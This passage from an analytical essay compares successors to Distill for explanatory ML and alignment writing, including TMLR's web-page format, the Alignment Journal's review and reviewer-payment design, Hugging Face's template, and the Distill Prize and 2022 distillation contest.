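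### The two acceptance criteria

TMLR's reviewers must answer two questions, which the journal's *Acceptance Criteria* explain in detail. The first and more important is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the article's claims. If it does not, authors can add evidence or claim less. The second is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and the article communicates them clearly.

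The journal deliberately sets a low bar for interest. An article meets it if some researchers in the area could learn something from the work, and reviewers who are unsure should assume that it does. They may not reject work because its method is not new or does not beat the best existing score. This removes one of the main obstacles that explanatory articles face at conferences.

The standard for clarity is also fairly low. Reviewers should object to poor presentation only if it seriously hinders readers from understanding the work and why it matters. TMLR adds that a paper produced by AI with little or no human involvement is unlikely to pass with current systems. A clear explanation helps an article avoid rejection but doesn't count as a contribution in itself, as it did on Distill's worksheet for reviewers.

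### The ban on reusing published work

TMLR does not accept articles that reuse text, figures or results their authors have published, or are about to publish, in another archival, peer-reviewed venue. This excludes expanded conference papers, which many other journals accept. Authors may reuse preprints and work from venues, such as workshops, that have declared in writing that they are non-archival.

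The rule allows an author to develop a post from a personal or company blog into a TMLR article, because a blog is not a peer-reviewed venue. Authors at VISxAI or in the ICLR track would need to check with the organisers, since neither venue's archival status is clear.

The rule also excludes articles that explain a paper the author has just published elsewhere, which is one of the most natural uses of the interactive format. For example, Google's researchers could not have published their Explorable on Patchscopes in TMLR if it reused figures or results from their ICML paper. Explaining someone else's work avoids this problem, but a method's inventor often knows it best.

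### Three hypothetical submissions

TMLR looks for surveys that draw new connections, identify trends or suggest open problems. Suppose a researcher writes an interactive survey of methods for breaking a model's activations into features, and argues from the equations that two methods, developed separately, solve almost the same problem. TMLR would probably accept the survey if her argument is sound. A survey that only summarised each method would have a weaker case, however good its figures were. An especially thorough or insightful survey can also earn a Survey Certification, a public endorsement from the editors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, received one in April 2025 (TMLR, 2025).

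Suppose two students repeat Arditi's experiment on the grid of words, switching off the same attention heads in the same model, and get similar results. TMLR's criteria describe nearly the same case, a class report that reruns published experiments. Such a report may teach the students a lot, but reviewers can reject it if it offers no insight that applies more widely. The students could improve their chances by testing several models and larger grids, and by finding the conditions under which the effect weakens. An interactive page would suit this version, since readers could choose a model, switch off heads and compare the results.

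Such a study could also earn a Reproducibility Certification, which requires analysis or insight beyond a simple check. *Revisiting Discover-then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues, received one in June 2025 (TMLR, 2025). It re-examines a type of model designed to base its predictions on concepts that people can understand.

The hardest case is a plain tutorial, such as an interactive introduction to attention with correct equations and excellent figures but no new finding. Its claims would easily pass the first test. The author could argue that it also passes the second, because many researchers would learn from it and the journal does not require a new method.

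TMLR asks for original papers, and none of the nine kinds it lists is a tutorial. The closest is work on "new approaches for analysis, visualization, and understanding" of learning systems. A new way of visualising attention would fit that description better than an improved explanation of an existing method. The criteria also refer throughout to an article's findings, and a tutorial may not have any. An editor could reasonably reject a tutorial as out of scope without sending it to reviewers.

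Outsiders cannot check how often this happens, because TMLR never makes desk-rejected submissions public. A desk rejection also uses up part of each author's annual submission quota. Someone planning a tutorial should therefore ask the editors before putting in the 100 hours of work that Distill expected from authors.

Much depends on the editors' reading. Goh's article on momentum, for example, mainly explained known mathematics, so he might have had to present his analysis to TMLR as a new framework or add a result of his own.

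### Distill's format without its editorial purpose

Beyond PDF adopts Distill's format, in which the reviewed article is a web page that can have interactive figures. TMLR has not adopted Distill's aim of rewarding explanation for its own sake. Its most relevant awards, for surveys and reproductions, together went to about 5% of its papers in 2024. The Featured Certification, for papers of very high quality, requires both a clear explanation and a significant, novel contribution.

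TMLR also has not taken over Distill's mentoring. Its action editors find reviewers, guide the discussion and decide on submissions, but they are not responsible for helping authors design figures. This spares the editors the workload that wore out Distill's volunteers, but it leaves authors with all the extra work of an interactive page.

TMLR could test why authors don't write web-page articles more clearly than a comparison of the ICLR track with VISxAI could. Within TMLR, an author who chooses a web page gets the same reviewers, criteria and academic credit as one who chooses a PDF. If lack of recognition was the main obstacle, a noticeable share of authors with suitable material should now choose the web format. If very few do, that would support the Distill editors' view that the main obstacle is the work involved, although some authors may not know about the format or may see little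 benefit in interactive figures.

### How many articles have appeared

The result of that test is not yet available. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no public count of Beyond PDF submissions or acceptances, and no separate list of the articles. Their subjects and authors are therefore unknown, so the format cannot be compared with the other venues by counting interpretability and safety articles.

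TMLR has announced an annual report for 2025 on its home page. The date given, 24 January 2025, is probably a mistake for 2026. Any figures in the report for Beyond PDF would be weak evidence of demand, because authors could use the format for only about a week before the holiday closure. The 2026 report should be the first to cover a reasonable period of use.

The journal's general list doesn't help much either. In a copy of TMLR's *Accepted papers* from August 2026, the first 109 entries all link to a PDF, and none has a Beyond PDF label. Some could still be web articles, since TMLR may not mark those separately. The list does suggest that few authors add optional extras. Only 12 of the 109 entries have a video, even though a video is usually much easier to make than an interactive page.

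Judging by their titles, at least four of these papers are about interpretability and at least one is about safety. The interpretability papers include *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which has a Featured Certification, and two on sparse autoencoders. These five papers make up about 5% of the entries, compared with one in eight at the ICLR track. But TMLR is so much larger that 5% of its 2025 output would be about 70 papers, several times the track's total.

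Well-known interpretability researchers were publishing in TMLR before it accepted web pages. In September 2025 TMLR (2025) certified *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose 29 authors include Lee Sharkey, Neel Nanda, David Bau and Martin Wattenberg. Researchers like these already regard TMLR as a respectable venue, but it still has to persuade them that an interactive version is worth the extra work when a PDF would earn the same credit.

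## The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is a new online journal for research on AI alignment. Its founders share Distill's aims of publishing articles as web pages, saving readers' time and accepting some work that adds understanding without a strictly new result. But they have no plans for interactive figures, and they cover a much narrower field than Distill did. By early September 2026 they had only begun inviting selected authors to submit, so most of their rules are untested.

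### People and funding

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are leading the launch as managing editors, according to the Alignment Journal's announcement of its editorial board. Riedel is a research scientist at the technology company NTT Research, and MacKinlay used to work at Data61, Australia's national information technology laboratory. They run operations and strategy, while eight senior editors decide by consensus on scope, acceptances and new editors. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to lead each paper's review. Seven advisers can see the whole editorial process, and any who agree to act as ombudsman hear complaints against the editors.

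The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT; Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for safe agents; and Daniel Murfet, who studies how neural networks develop during training. The advisers include Paul Christiano, an originator of RLHF, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on AI safety at OpenAI. Another adviser, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the only Distill article that is clearly about safety.

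The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional money, and NTT Research provides in-kind support. For now the journal belongs to Principles of Intelligence, which runs the PIBBSS research fellowship, but the founders expect to turn it into an independent nonprofit.

The founders plan to pay reviewers but not editors. Editors should have less work than at Distill, because a software lead and a head of operations handle technical and administrative tasks, and the founders don't expect editors to coach authors or design figures.

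### Complaints about existing venues

Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, in *An Alignment Journal*, set out the journal's design on 7 April 2026 and asked for comments. They argued that alignment research has no natural home, because each kind of venue fails it in a different way:

| Existing venue | The founders' complaints |
|---|---|
| Traditional journals | Slow, expensive and conservative; often unfamiliar with the alignment literature |
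| Machine learning conferences | Too much emphasis on short-term capabilities; a limited pool of rushed reviewers; often no support for work beyond computer science |
| Workshops | Weak filtering, expensive travel and no formal publication to help a career |
| Preprints and forums | Very fast, but deep expert review only for the most popular work, and little academic reward for the people who provide it |

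A conference of their own would not have met the journal founders' needs. They want to publish throughout the year and use reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, but a conference can draw many of its reviewers from the authors who submit. They also think fixed deadlines can make reviewers careless.

The journal grew out of the proceedings of ILIAD, a series of alignment conferences. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (ILIAD, 2025), some academics consider alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier literature, while some alignment researchers consider academia slow, incremental and obsessed with credentials. The organisers saw a good deal of truth in both complaints. They also took inspiration from Distill, while keeping in mind why it had closed.

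These criticisms are plausible, but the founders offer little evidence of how much good work goes unreviewed. They also say little about TMLR, which already reviews papers all year without requiring new methods. Their design post mentions it only as an example of how to award certifications, although Gautam Kamath, who co-wrote TMLR's annual report, gave them feedback. Their case is strongest for subjects such as decision theory or moral philosophy, where a machine learning journal may lack suitable reviewers.

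### Reviewer abstracts

Reviewers may spend days on a paper, yet readers often learn only that the journal accepted it. Publishing the whole discussion would give readers more information, but the founders think public review makes reviewers less honest and authors more defensive. They also think readers struggle to follow a long exchange in which many of the disagreements are later resolved.

Their alternative is the reviewer abstract, a short public assessment of an accepted paper that one of its reviewers writes for prospective readers. It appears beside the authors' abstract. The reviewer summarises the paper, relates it to earlier work, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and says who is likely to find it useful.

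The editor chooses who writes the abstract, and the writer can use material from the whole review discussion. The paper's authors do not have to endorse the abstract. If they object to a passage and can't get it changed, they can withdraw the paper, though the editor will first try hard to find wording that both sides can accept. Any reviewer can sign the abstract.

The founders considered having editors write these abstracts, since an editor might summarize the discussion more neutrally, while a reviewer might just repeat their first report. They chose reviewers because the editors are unpaid and usually know the paper in less detail.

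One of the Alignment Journal's three published examples concerns Aryeh Brill's paper *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*. Brill's abstract reports that general capabilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale". In the reviewer abstract, Rif A. Saurous explains the mechanism. Brill's mathematical model has a fixed capacity, divided between circuits that each serve a single task and general circuits that use more capacity but help with every task. The best allocation uses only single-task circuits when capacity is small, but suddenly includes a large share of general circuits once capacity passes a threshold.

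Saurous then gives caveats that are missing from Brill's abstract. Nothing in the model learns, and Brill leaves out training dynamics and the amount of available data. He also does not explain why so many general circuits appear at once, and it is unclear which parameter values are realistic. A reader hoping to predict the abilities of real systems would learn from these caveats that the threshold comes from an idealised calculation.

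Reviewer abstracts are the part of the journal closest to Distill's original purpose. They reduce what Olah and Carter call research debt. The journal would also pay people for this work, which Distill could not do for its authors. But the suggested length in the pilot was 150 to 500 words, which is enough to help a reader choose a paper, though not to teach a difficult idea as Goh's article on momentum did.

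The founders were very pleased with the abstracts, but they selected the three examples themselves and report no test of whether readers found them useful. Reviewers may also find the instructions hard to follow. The pilot's organisers asked reviewers to describe specific strengths and faults and avoid an overall verdict, yet one of the published examples ends with an assurance that interested readers will find the paper worth reading carefully.

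### Semi-confidential review

Reviewers will know who the authors are, but authors will not know who the reviewers are until the journal accepts the paper. TMLR and the ICLR track use double-blind review instead. The founders think trying to hide authors' names is hopeless because most papers are already online as preprints and language models can help guess who wrote them.

The discussion stays confidential during review. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewer abstract and, by default, the reviewers' names. If they reject it, the reviewers stay anonymous, but the authors can make the discussion public if they think it was unfair. The journal plans to announce every paper that passes the initial desk check, so outsiders could infer that a paper was later rejected or withdrawn.

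These rules hold reviewers more accountable for approving a weak paper than for blocking a good one. The founders acknowledge that an anonymous reviewer could still unfairly get a paper rejected. A junior reviewer also takes a risk by criticising a senior researcher's paper, because the author will normally learn the reviewer's name if the editors accept it. Editors can grant permanent anonymity, but only in unusual circumstances.

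### Finding reviewers

ILIAD's first proceedings showed why the choice of reviewers matters. The organisers randomly assigned each submitting author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The nine accepted papers came out more than eight months after the conference.

The new journal will use several methods to find reviewers. Authors can suggest reviewers, although editors will typically invite at most one of those suggested. Researchers can also browse the papers under review on the journal's website and volunteer to review one, as they already can at the journal SciPost Physics. The editor decides whether each volunteer is qualified.

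Editors will also get suggestions from language models. In a post on adapting to AI, the Alignment Journal's founders explain that some matching software learns which topics are related from citations. If two groups work on the same idea under different names and never cite each other, this software would treat their work as unrelated, but a language model might recognise the shared idea. The founders have had some positive anecdotal reports of this approach but have not published a systematic test.

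Reviewers may use AI however they like. The journal may also buy specialised AI reports, at around $30 each, and show them to reviewers who have already submitted their own. In the same post, the founders summarise a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where the organisers gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors, but often complained that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. AI reports may therefore help check whether a paper is correct, but people still have to judge whether it offers any insight.

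### How the payment formula works

The founders expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. They suggested this formula as a starting point:

payment = m × (100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a

Here p is the number of pages, excluding appendices, and w is how many weeks before the four-week deadline the reviewer submits the review. The multiplier m is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for a standard one. In the last term, a is 1 if the reviewer writes the reviewer abstract, which adds $300, and 0 otherwise.

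The founders give two examples for a 20-page paper:

| Part of the payment | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, plus reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay (100 + 20 × 20) | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | none | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | none | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Only the base pay doubles, so quality counts for more than speed. On a 20-page paper, an excellent rating is worth $500, while even a review delivered on the first day would earn a speed bonus of $400.

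A paper with three reviewers, two paid $600 and one paid $1,500, would cost $2,700 in reviewer pay. That is close to the average of about $3,000 per paper that the founders consider reasonable, though they had not yet settled the number of reviewers. They point out that a typical research paper in the US costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

Paying reviewers by the page could discourage explanation. Ten extra pages of worked examples would add $200 to the cost of each standard review and $400 to each excellent one. The founders accept that editors on a budget would prefer short papers, since long ones take reviewers more time. But examples can make an argument quicker to check. An author could avoid the extra cost by moving the examples to an appendix, where fewer readers would probably see them.

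The founders also list risks of paying reviewers. Payment might weaken reviewers' sense of duty, cause disputes over which reviews are excellent, or tempt editors to favour friends. Outsiders might see it as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some reviewers, including many government employees and foreign students on education visas, can't accept payment. The journal would let them direct the money to a charity, which the founders admit is a weaker incentive. The founders plan to change or drop the payments if they do harm.

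### The ODYSSEY pilot

The founders tried a simpler scheme for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, ILIAD's August 2025 conference in Berkeley. ILIAD described it as a conference of over 100 people with a mathematical focus. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400, and the writer of the reviewer abstract received another $100. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at $300 each, the total came to about $850:

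2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850

First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond in the later discussion. The founders thought tying payment to the whole exchange rather than the first report might help. They also noted that the first reports may have been prompt because of the conference's deadlines rather than the payment. They had worried that authors and reviewers would argue over the reviewer abstracts, but this rarely happened.

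The pilot provides little evidence on whether paying reviewers works. When the founders described it in April 2026, they had not yet surveyed the reviewers about the scheme or paid them, so the $850 was an estimate of what they owed. They report no comparison with unpaid reviewers. The pilot also did not include the new formula's speed bonus or payment by length.

### Would an explanatory article get in?

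The journal has three main criteria. A paper must be correct, it must advance people's principled understanding of intelligent systems, and it must be "the most valuable thing to read now" for at least some alignment researchers. The last criterion is stricter than TMLR's test of interest.

Explanatory work can meet all three. The editors do not require strict novelty, and they explicitly welcome insightful synthesis and "translational" work. ILIAD's organisers had also been encouraging when a reader asked in 2025 whether a paper comparing definitions of "agent" would suit the proceedings. They replied that they would love to see one. They cared whether at least a few researchers would find it significantly more useful than existing work.

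The journal's scope excludes many other explanations. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They will desk-reject surveys without deep synthesis, as well as interpretability papers that report what a model contains but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

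Much of Distill's interpretability work would probably fail this test. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, for example, mainly reports what researchers found inside particular models. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which Irving co-wrote, would also be a difficult case. It is partly a research agenda, and research agendas need a strong technical or conceptual contribution to pass desk review. The editors are also currently unlikely to review work on human-AI interaction.

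Some of the critical posts from the ICLR track come closer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* examines what a common type of experiment can prove, a question the journal's editors want answered, though its author would probably need to add a more formal argument. Arditi's explanation of the word grid includes a general mathematical model of how such a picture can arise as a side effect, which he could also develop into a more formal argument. The editors also invite refutations of published results, and Chandna and colleagues' post on RLHF is one. But it concerns bugs in one experiment's code, so they would need to add a broader claim about what human feedback can teach a model.

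As at TMLR, a survey showing that two methods are nearly equivalent would have a good chance of acceptance. A plain tutorial would have a good chance only if the editors accepted that it advanced understanding of AI rather than just repeating what specialists already know. One argument for publishing tutorials is that the founders hope to attract researchers from neighbouring fields, for whom a good introduction might be the most valuable thing to read.

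The journal is archival but, unlike TMLR, will consider a substantially extended version of a conference paper. New theoretical results or significant new analysis can justify a second publication. Extra background material is not enough, so authors can't use the journal just to publish a more readable version of a terse conference paper.

### Web pages without interactive figures

Authors submit a PDF for review and send the journal a source file only after acceptance, preferably in a format such as LaTeX or Markdown. The founders mention Distill's version of R Markdown as another option. Staff plan to turn the source file into a web page with text that fits a phone screen, and readers could use a PDF instead. Each paper would have a DOI and a licence allowing others to reuse it, and the founders expect to charge neither authors nor readers.

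The plan takes account of how much labour Distill required. Authors don't have to format their papers until they know the result, and staff do most of the conversion. The founders leave out interactive content because they think its benefit is too small to justify the effort. They warned in April that the conversion would be difficult and that the journal might launch with only PDFs.

The Alignment Journal also requires authors to post a preprint under their own names on one of five repositories, including arXiv, SSRN and PhilPapers. This suits conventional papers better than interactive pages, which generally need a static version for the repository. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that a repository does not accept, which might cover some web articles, but reviewers would still need a PDF. Someone with an article like Goh's would therefore have to write a version that works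 without the sliders and host the live page elsewhere.

ILIAD's organisers had also considered letting authors update articles after publication while keeping the reviewed version online. The journal's current policy describes published articles as unchanging, so authors could not improve an explanation after readers pointed out what confused them.

### Readers' objections

Comments on the founders' posts raised several problems, and Riedel answered many of them. One reader feared an inevitable increase in low-quality AI-generated papers and wanted a filter for them. Riedel replied that editors could reject them by hand at first, but was unsure how soon they would need automatic tools. Riedel also noted that the physics journal Quantum readily waives its fees and still does not seem to have been overrun.

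Another reader asked about highly speculative philosophy. Riedel thought a new technical journal could damage its reputation by publishing in fields with less objective standards, but also saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered. The scope announced later is a compromise, since the editors welcome moral philosophy if its arguments are precise.

Riedel was less receptive to a proposal for an extra abstract for journalists. The journal is mainly for other researchers, and popular coverage is not one of its goals. Distill had a broader view of who might benefit from a clear explanation.

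Riedel said money from AI companies would create more risk of bias than it was worth, though the journal might consider personal donations from their employees. Refusing corporate money does not remove every conflict of interest, since Tsimerman works at OpenAI and the senior editor Benjamin Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind. In April the founders were still discussing their conflict of interest policy.

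### Status in October 2026

The founders originally expected to take their first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. By early September they were inviting authors whose papers they had selected, and other authors could email to request an invitation. They planned to open submissions to everyone sometime in October. As of 7 October, they do not seem to have announced that submissions are open to everyone, or to have announced any published papers or submission figures.

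Riedel's long-term goal is to publish papers about a month after submission. The proposed deadline for a first review is four weeks, so meeting that goal would require reviewers to finish early and authors to respond almost immediately. In 2024, TMLR typically took about three months to decide on a short paper.

It is too early to count how many interpretability and safety authors the journal has attracted. Once it publishes regularly, nearly all its papers should count as safety work because of its scope, so it will be more informative to count the explanatory articles and see whether the editors accept any whose main merit is a clearer account of something already known.

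## Templates, prizes and contests without a journal

When Distill launched in March 2017, DeepMind described it as a combination of a journal, prizes and tools for making interactive essays. The ICLR track, TMLR's web format and the Alignment Journal are successors to the journal part. Other people have offered only tools or only prizes, and let authors publish wherever they liked.

### Hugging Face's article template

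In September 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released a free template for research articles on the web. Its manual, *Bringing paper to life* (2025), is also a sample article. In it, Thibaud Frere wrote that the project stands in "direct continuity" with Distill. According to one copy of the manual, the template is for scientists who write papers for the web and educators who build explorable lessons.

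An author writes the article in one text file, mostly in Markdown, with equations in LaTeX notation. The title, authors, affiliations and date go at the top. References go in a BibTeX file, and images, data and interactive figures have their own folders. Authors with a draft in LaTeX or the note-taking program Notion can try an automatic import, which Frere labels experimental.

The software builds a web page that also works on a phone. It makes a table of contents from the headings, numbers the footnotes, formats the references and produces a PDF. If the author hosts the page on Hugging Face, the service rebuilds and republishes it after each uploaded change. The finished files also work on any ordinary web host.

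Frere promises that authors need no knowledge of the web, which is truer of the text than of the figures. An author writing something like Goh's article on momentum could type the prose and formulas directly into the template. The sliders would need a separate HTML file with code that runs gradient descent and redraws the path. The template could then insert that file with a single line.

Frere suggests asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write such files, and supplies a set of conventions for it to follow. His sample request is for a chart of a three-column data file, a much simpler figure than Goh's. An author who can't read the code may miss mistakes or shortcuts in it, like the simplified algorithm in Willison's sorting animation. Authors can also adapt the template's sample figures, including one in which a small neural network classifies a digit the reader draws.

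Hugging Face showcases three articles made with the template. *The Smol Training Playbook* explains the decisions and setbacks of training a language model, and one of its charts lets readers zoom in on training curves and smooth them. *FineVision* presents an open dataset for training vision-language models. The third article describes how programmers maintain a software library with more than 400 models. None of the three is about interpretability or safety, though the template's gallery has other articles. The *Playbook* comes closest to an explanatory article in Distill's sense, since *FineVision* mainly introduces a dataset.

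Nobody reviews or selects what people publish with the template. One public copy on Hugging Face, called "tinydreamer", still has the sample title and introduction but looks as professional as a finished article, so readers can't tell from the design whether anyone has checked a page.

Authors who use the template also have to arrange lasting credit for their work themselves. The template has a place for a DOI, but the author has to get one elsewhere, and the page stays online only as long as someone keeps hosting it. Posting the automatic PDF as a preprint may help, but its readers would lose the interactive figures.

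### The Distill Prize

The Distill Prize was meant to pay people for explanatory work. Distill announced annual prizes of $10,000 each, starting in 2018, with decisions by the end of February. The number of winners would depend on how much outstanding work there was. People could nominate others but not themselves, and OpenAI noted that work published in any venue could win. The prize was legally separate from the journal and gave Distill articles no preference.

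Chris Olah, DeepMind, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jeff Dean of Google endowed the Distill Prize with $125,000, enough for 12 awards. Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 of this in March 2017 under its programme on risks from advanced AI, and agreed to administer the prize. In *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, it said it hoped to encourage a culture of understanding machine learning systems thoroughly, which might make harmful side effects less likely. It also wanted to meet researchers who write clearly, since they might be more open to thinking about AI risk. Better interpretability was another possible benefit, but not a major reason for the grant.

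The judges fell behind schedule, and by August 2018 they had received 59 submissions and awarded nothing. Several submissions were lecture series lasting many hours, which Distill's editors admitted they had no good way to evaluate. The editors also blamed their own perfectionism. They hoped to award the prize by Thanksgiving that year, but they seem never to have announced a winner or publicly explained what happened to the endowment. Distill's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, still advertises the $10,000 prizes alongside the notice that the journal is on indefinite hiatus.

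Even a well-run prize would have been a poor substitute for pay. If the judges had chosen three winners from the 59 submissions, most authors would have received nothing. The average payout would have been about $500 per submission, or $5 an hour for an article that took 100 hours.

### The 2022 distillation contest

In AI safety, people often call a clearer explanation of existing research a "distillation". The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in a post, *Call for Distillers*, that the field needed more people to write them. The post inspired Aris, an organiser of the effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, to run a contest for students. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI risk a priority.

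Aris announced the contest on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in *Calling for Student Submissions*. It ran from 13 April to 20 May 2022. Entrants chose a piece of alignment research, said which parts they would cover, and explained them more clearly with a new example or application. They could also add their own solution to a problem in the original. The suggested reading included *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a series by Evan Hubinger, and the technical report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

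Any university student in the world could enter, though Aris mainly hoped for undergraduates. When a reader asked about independent researchers, Aris kept the contest limited to students because it was meant to help university groups grow. It was therefore a way to recruit people to AI safety as well as to get explanations written.

At first the contest accepted only PDFs. On LessWrong, a reader called dragice asked why, given that Distill had shown what interactive explanations could do, and suggested allowing web pages built with Distill's template (*All of dragice's Comments + Replies*). Someone else pointed out that fewer people read a piece if they have to click through to a PDF. Aris then changed the form to accept links as well as attachments. Aris also planned to encourage entrants to submit to Distill, but another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Distill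 had stopped taking submissions nine months earlier.

The contest had 48 entries after Aris removed duplicates and earlier drafts. Five judges, all working on alignment, scored the entries, with two judges per entry. To correct for strict and generous judges, Aris divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. Nineteen entries scored above average with both of their judges. Aris then ranked the leading entries separately by each of their two scores and added the ranks, and the lowest totals won. Using ranks also limited the effect of an "X-factor" category, in which judges could add as many points as they liked.

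| Prize | Offered | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 1 | 1 |
| $1,250 | 1 | 1 |
| $500 | up to 5 | 6 |
| $250 | up to 10 | 9 |
| Total | up to $8,750 | $9,000 |

Adam Khoja of Berkeley won first prize for *Understanding Selection Theorems*, which explains Wentworth's programme for working out what kinds of agents tend to emerge from selection processes such as evolution or training. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, on small changes that can fool a classifier when applied to many different images. By the rule used for the other venues, the first is a safety piece and the second is borderline.

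It is harder to tell how carefully the judges checked the entries for mistakes. Before the deadline, a reader worried that a distillation could look good but contain subtle misunderstandings that only a specialist would notice. The choice of judges partly answered this concern, but Aris did not mention "rigor of work", one of the criteria in the call, when later describing the scoring. Aris also disclosed that one entry had received $500 because of an error in the record of the scores.

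Winners got money and useful introductions, but not a citable publication. Aris put their names on the group's website, and people asked for the winners' contact details to invite them to events. Aris also asked Wentworth for feedback, and reported that Khoja was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. This may help a student hoping to enter the field more than a publication would.

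Running the contest took Aris about 60 to 80 hours and other people about 70, or roughly three hours per entry in total. Distill's editors had spent far more time on each article, but they were helping authors improve their work, while the contest's judges only scored entries.

### Later contests

The contest was the second in a series that Aris planned to continue. The first was smaller, with seven entries. Another student contest, *Edit Your Source Code*, followed later in 2022, but the distillation contest does not seem to have been repeated. Other organisers offered $20,000 in April 2022 for short arguments that AI safety matters, and another $20,000 in August for public materials about it. Neither seems to have become a regular event.

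The machine learning magazine The Gradient has also advertised an essay contest for writing that technical readers outside the author's subfield could follow. The call is undated and lists the prizes as "TBD", so it is unclear whether the contest paid anyone.

Much larger sums went to new ideas. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports awards of $70,000 to eight people for proposals on ELK, a problem that students could explain in Aris's contest. The average was $8,750 per person, compared with about $530 per prize in the distillation contest. Open Philanthropy paid $50,000 for each first prize in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, which rewarded work that challenged Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Each of those prizes was twice its total contribution to the Distill Prize. The comparison is rough, since a new proposal may take much more work than a student's explanation, but it suggests that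 AI safety funders were willing to run large contests and rarely used them to reward explanation.

### Can good tools replace a journal?

Explanatory writers face at least three obstacles: the work of making a page, the lack of pay and the lack of recognition. The template, the prize and the contest each addressed a different combination of these obstacles.

| | Work of making a page | Pay | Recognition |
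|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's template | Less work on layout; figures still need code | None | None from the template itself |
| Distill Prize | No change | $10,000 promised; no known award | Intended, for work from any venue |
| 2022 distillation contest | A plain written explanation was enough | $250 to $2,500 for 17 entries | Names on a website and introductions |

If labour is the main obstacle, as Distill's editors argued in 2021, most authors need a good template and somewhere to host the page, not a journal. Distill cited the researcher David Ha and his collaborators, who published their article on world models on its own website using Distill's template. Such a site is a neutral venue, as Distill was. Self-publication is fast, and authors don't have to fit a journal's scope or format.

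In response to the loss of peer review, the editors also pointed to the comments many authors already get from colleagues before submitting a paper. They thought this informal review was often quicker and more constructive, because authors are keen to organise it and readers want to help someone they know. Formal reviewers often have too many papers and little reason to hurry. The editors had found that reviewers put far more effort into Distill's discussion articles, where their comments mattered to the field and counted as a contribution. They therefore thought reviewers should concentrate on important or disputed papers.

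This works best for authors with knowledgeable friends. A student at a university with no alignment researchers may have nobody to ask, and the editors conceded that journals give junior researchers feedback they might not get elsewhere. Colleagues can also miss errors. Goh's article had unusually good informal help but still contained errors when it went to review.

Readers also need someone to choose what is worth their time. Greydanus valued Distill for collecting the field's most important ideas when many papers were poorly written or soon out of date. Easier tools may make this problem worse, because they help people publish weak explanations as well as good ones.

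Recognition can come from outside conventional publishing. Kent Anderson of The Scholarly Kitchen claimed that Distill needed an editorial board and a layer of management to be a true academic journal. Stephen Downes, who comments on education and technology, replied that people already took it seriously. But Distill had editors and reviewers, so his reply doesn't show that a template could earn the same respect.

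Distill's editors hoped that other forms of review would develop separately from publishing, though they still saw a lasting role for journals in a few cases. A prize open to work from any venue is one way to separate the two, since authors can publish their own work and judges can pick out the best of it afterwards. The Distill Prize was designed this way, but it stalled because the judges could not get through 59 submissions. Templates save authors time but don't reduce the time judges need to read and compare submissions.

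## Where Distill's interpretability authors published after 2021

After Distill closed, its founders, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, kept publishing interactive articles about the insides of neural networks. Most appeared on a website run by their employer, Anthropic, an AI company that Olah co-founded. Distill's other leading interpretability authors published on company and institute websites, at conferences and in an academic journal.

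### A sample of six authors

The sample is the first-named author of each of Distill's seven clear interpretability entries. It has six people because Olah was named first on both *Feature Visualization* and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The others are Carter (*Activation Atlas*), Andreas Madsen (*Visualizing memorization in RNNs*), Nick Cammarata (the *Circuits* thread), Jacob Hilton (*Understanding RL Vision*) and Gabriel Goh (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*). Choosing one person per entry oversimplifies the *Circuits* thread, whose articles had different lead authors, including Olah.

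The table lists some of their best-known interpretability work since 2022. It leaves out short notes and many minor papers.

| Work | Authors from the sample | Main outlet | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) | Olah | Transformer Circuits Thread | Company site |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) | Olah | Transformer Circuits Thread | Company site |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) | Olah, Carter | Transformer Circuits Thread | Company site |
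| *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) | Olah, Carter | Transformer Circuits Thread | Company site |
| *Circuit Tracing* (2025) | Olah, Carter | Transformer Circuits Thread | Company site |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) | Olah, Carter | Transformer Circuits Thread | Company site |
| *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) | Cammarata, Goh | OpenAI's website | Company site |
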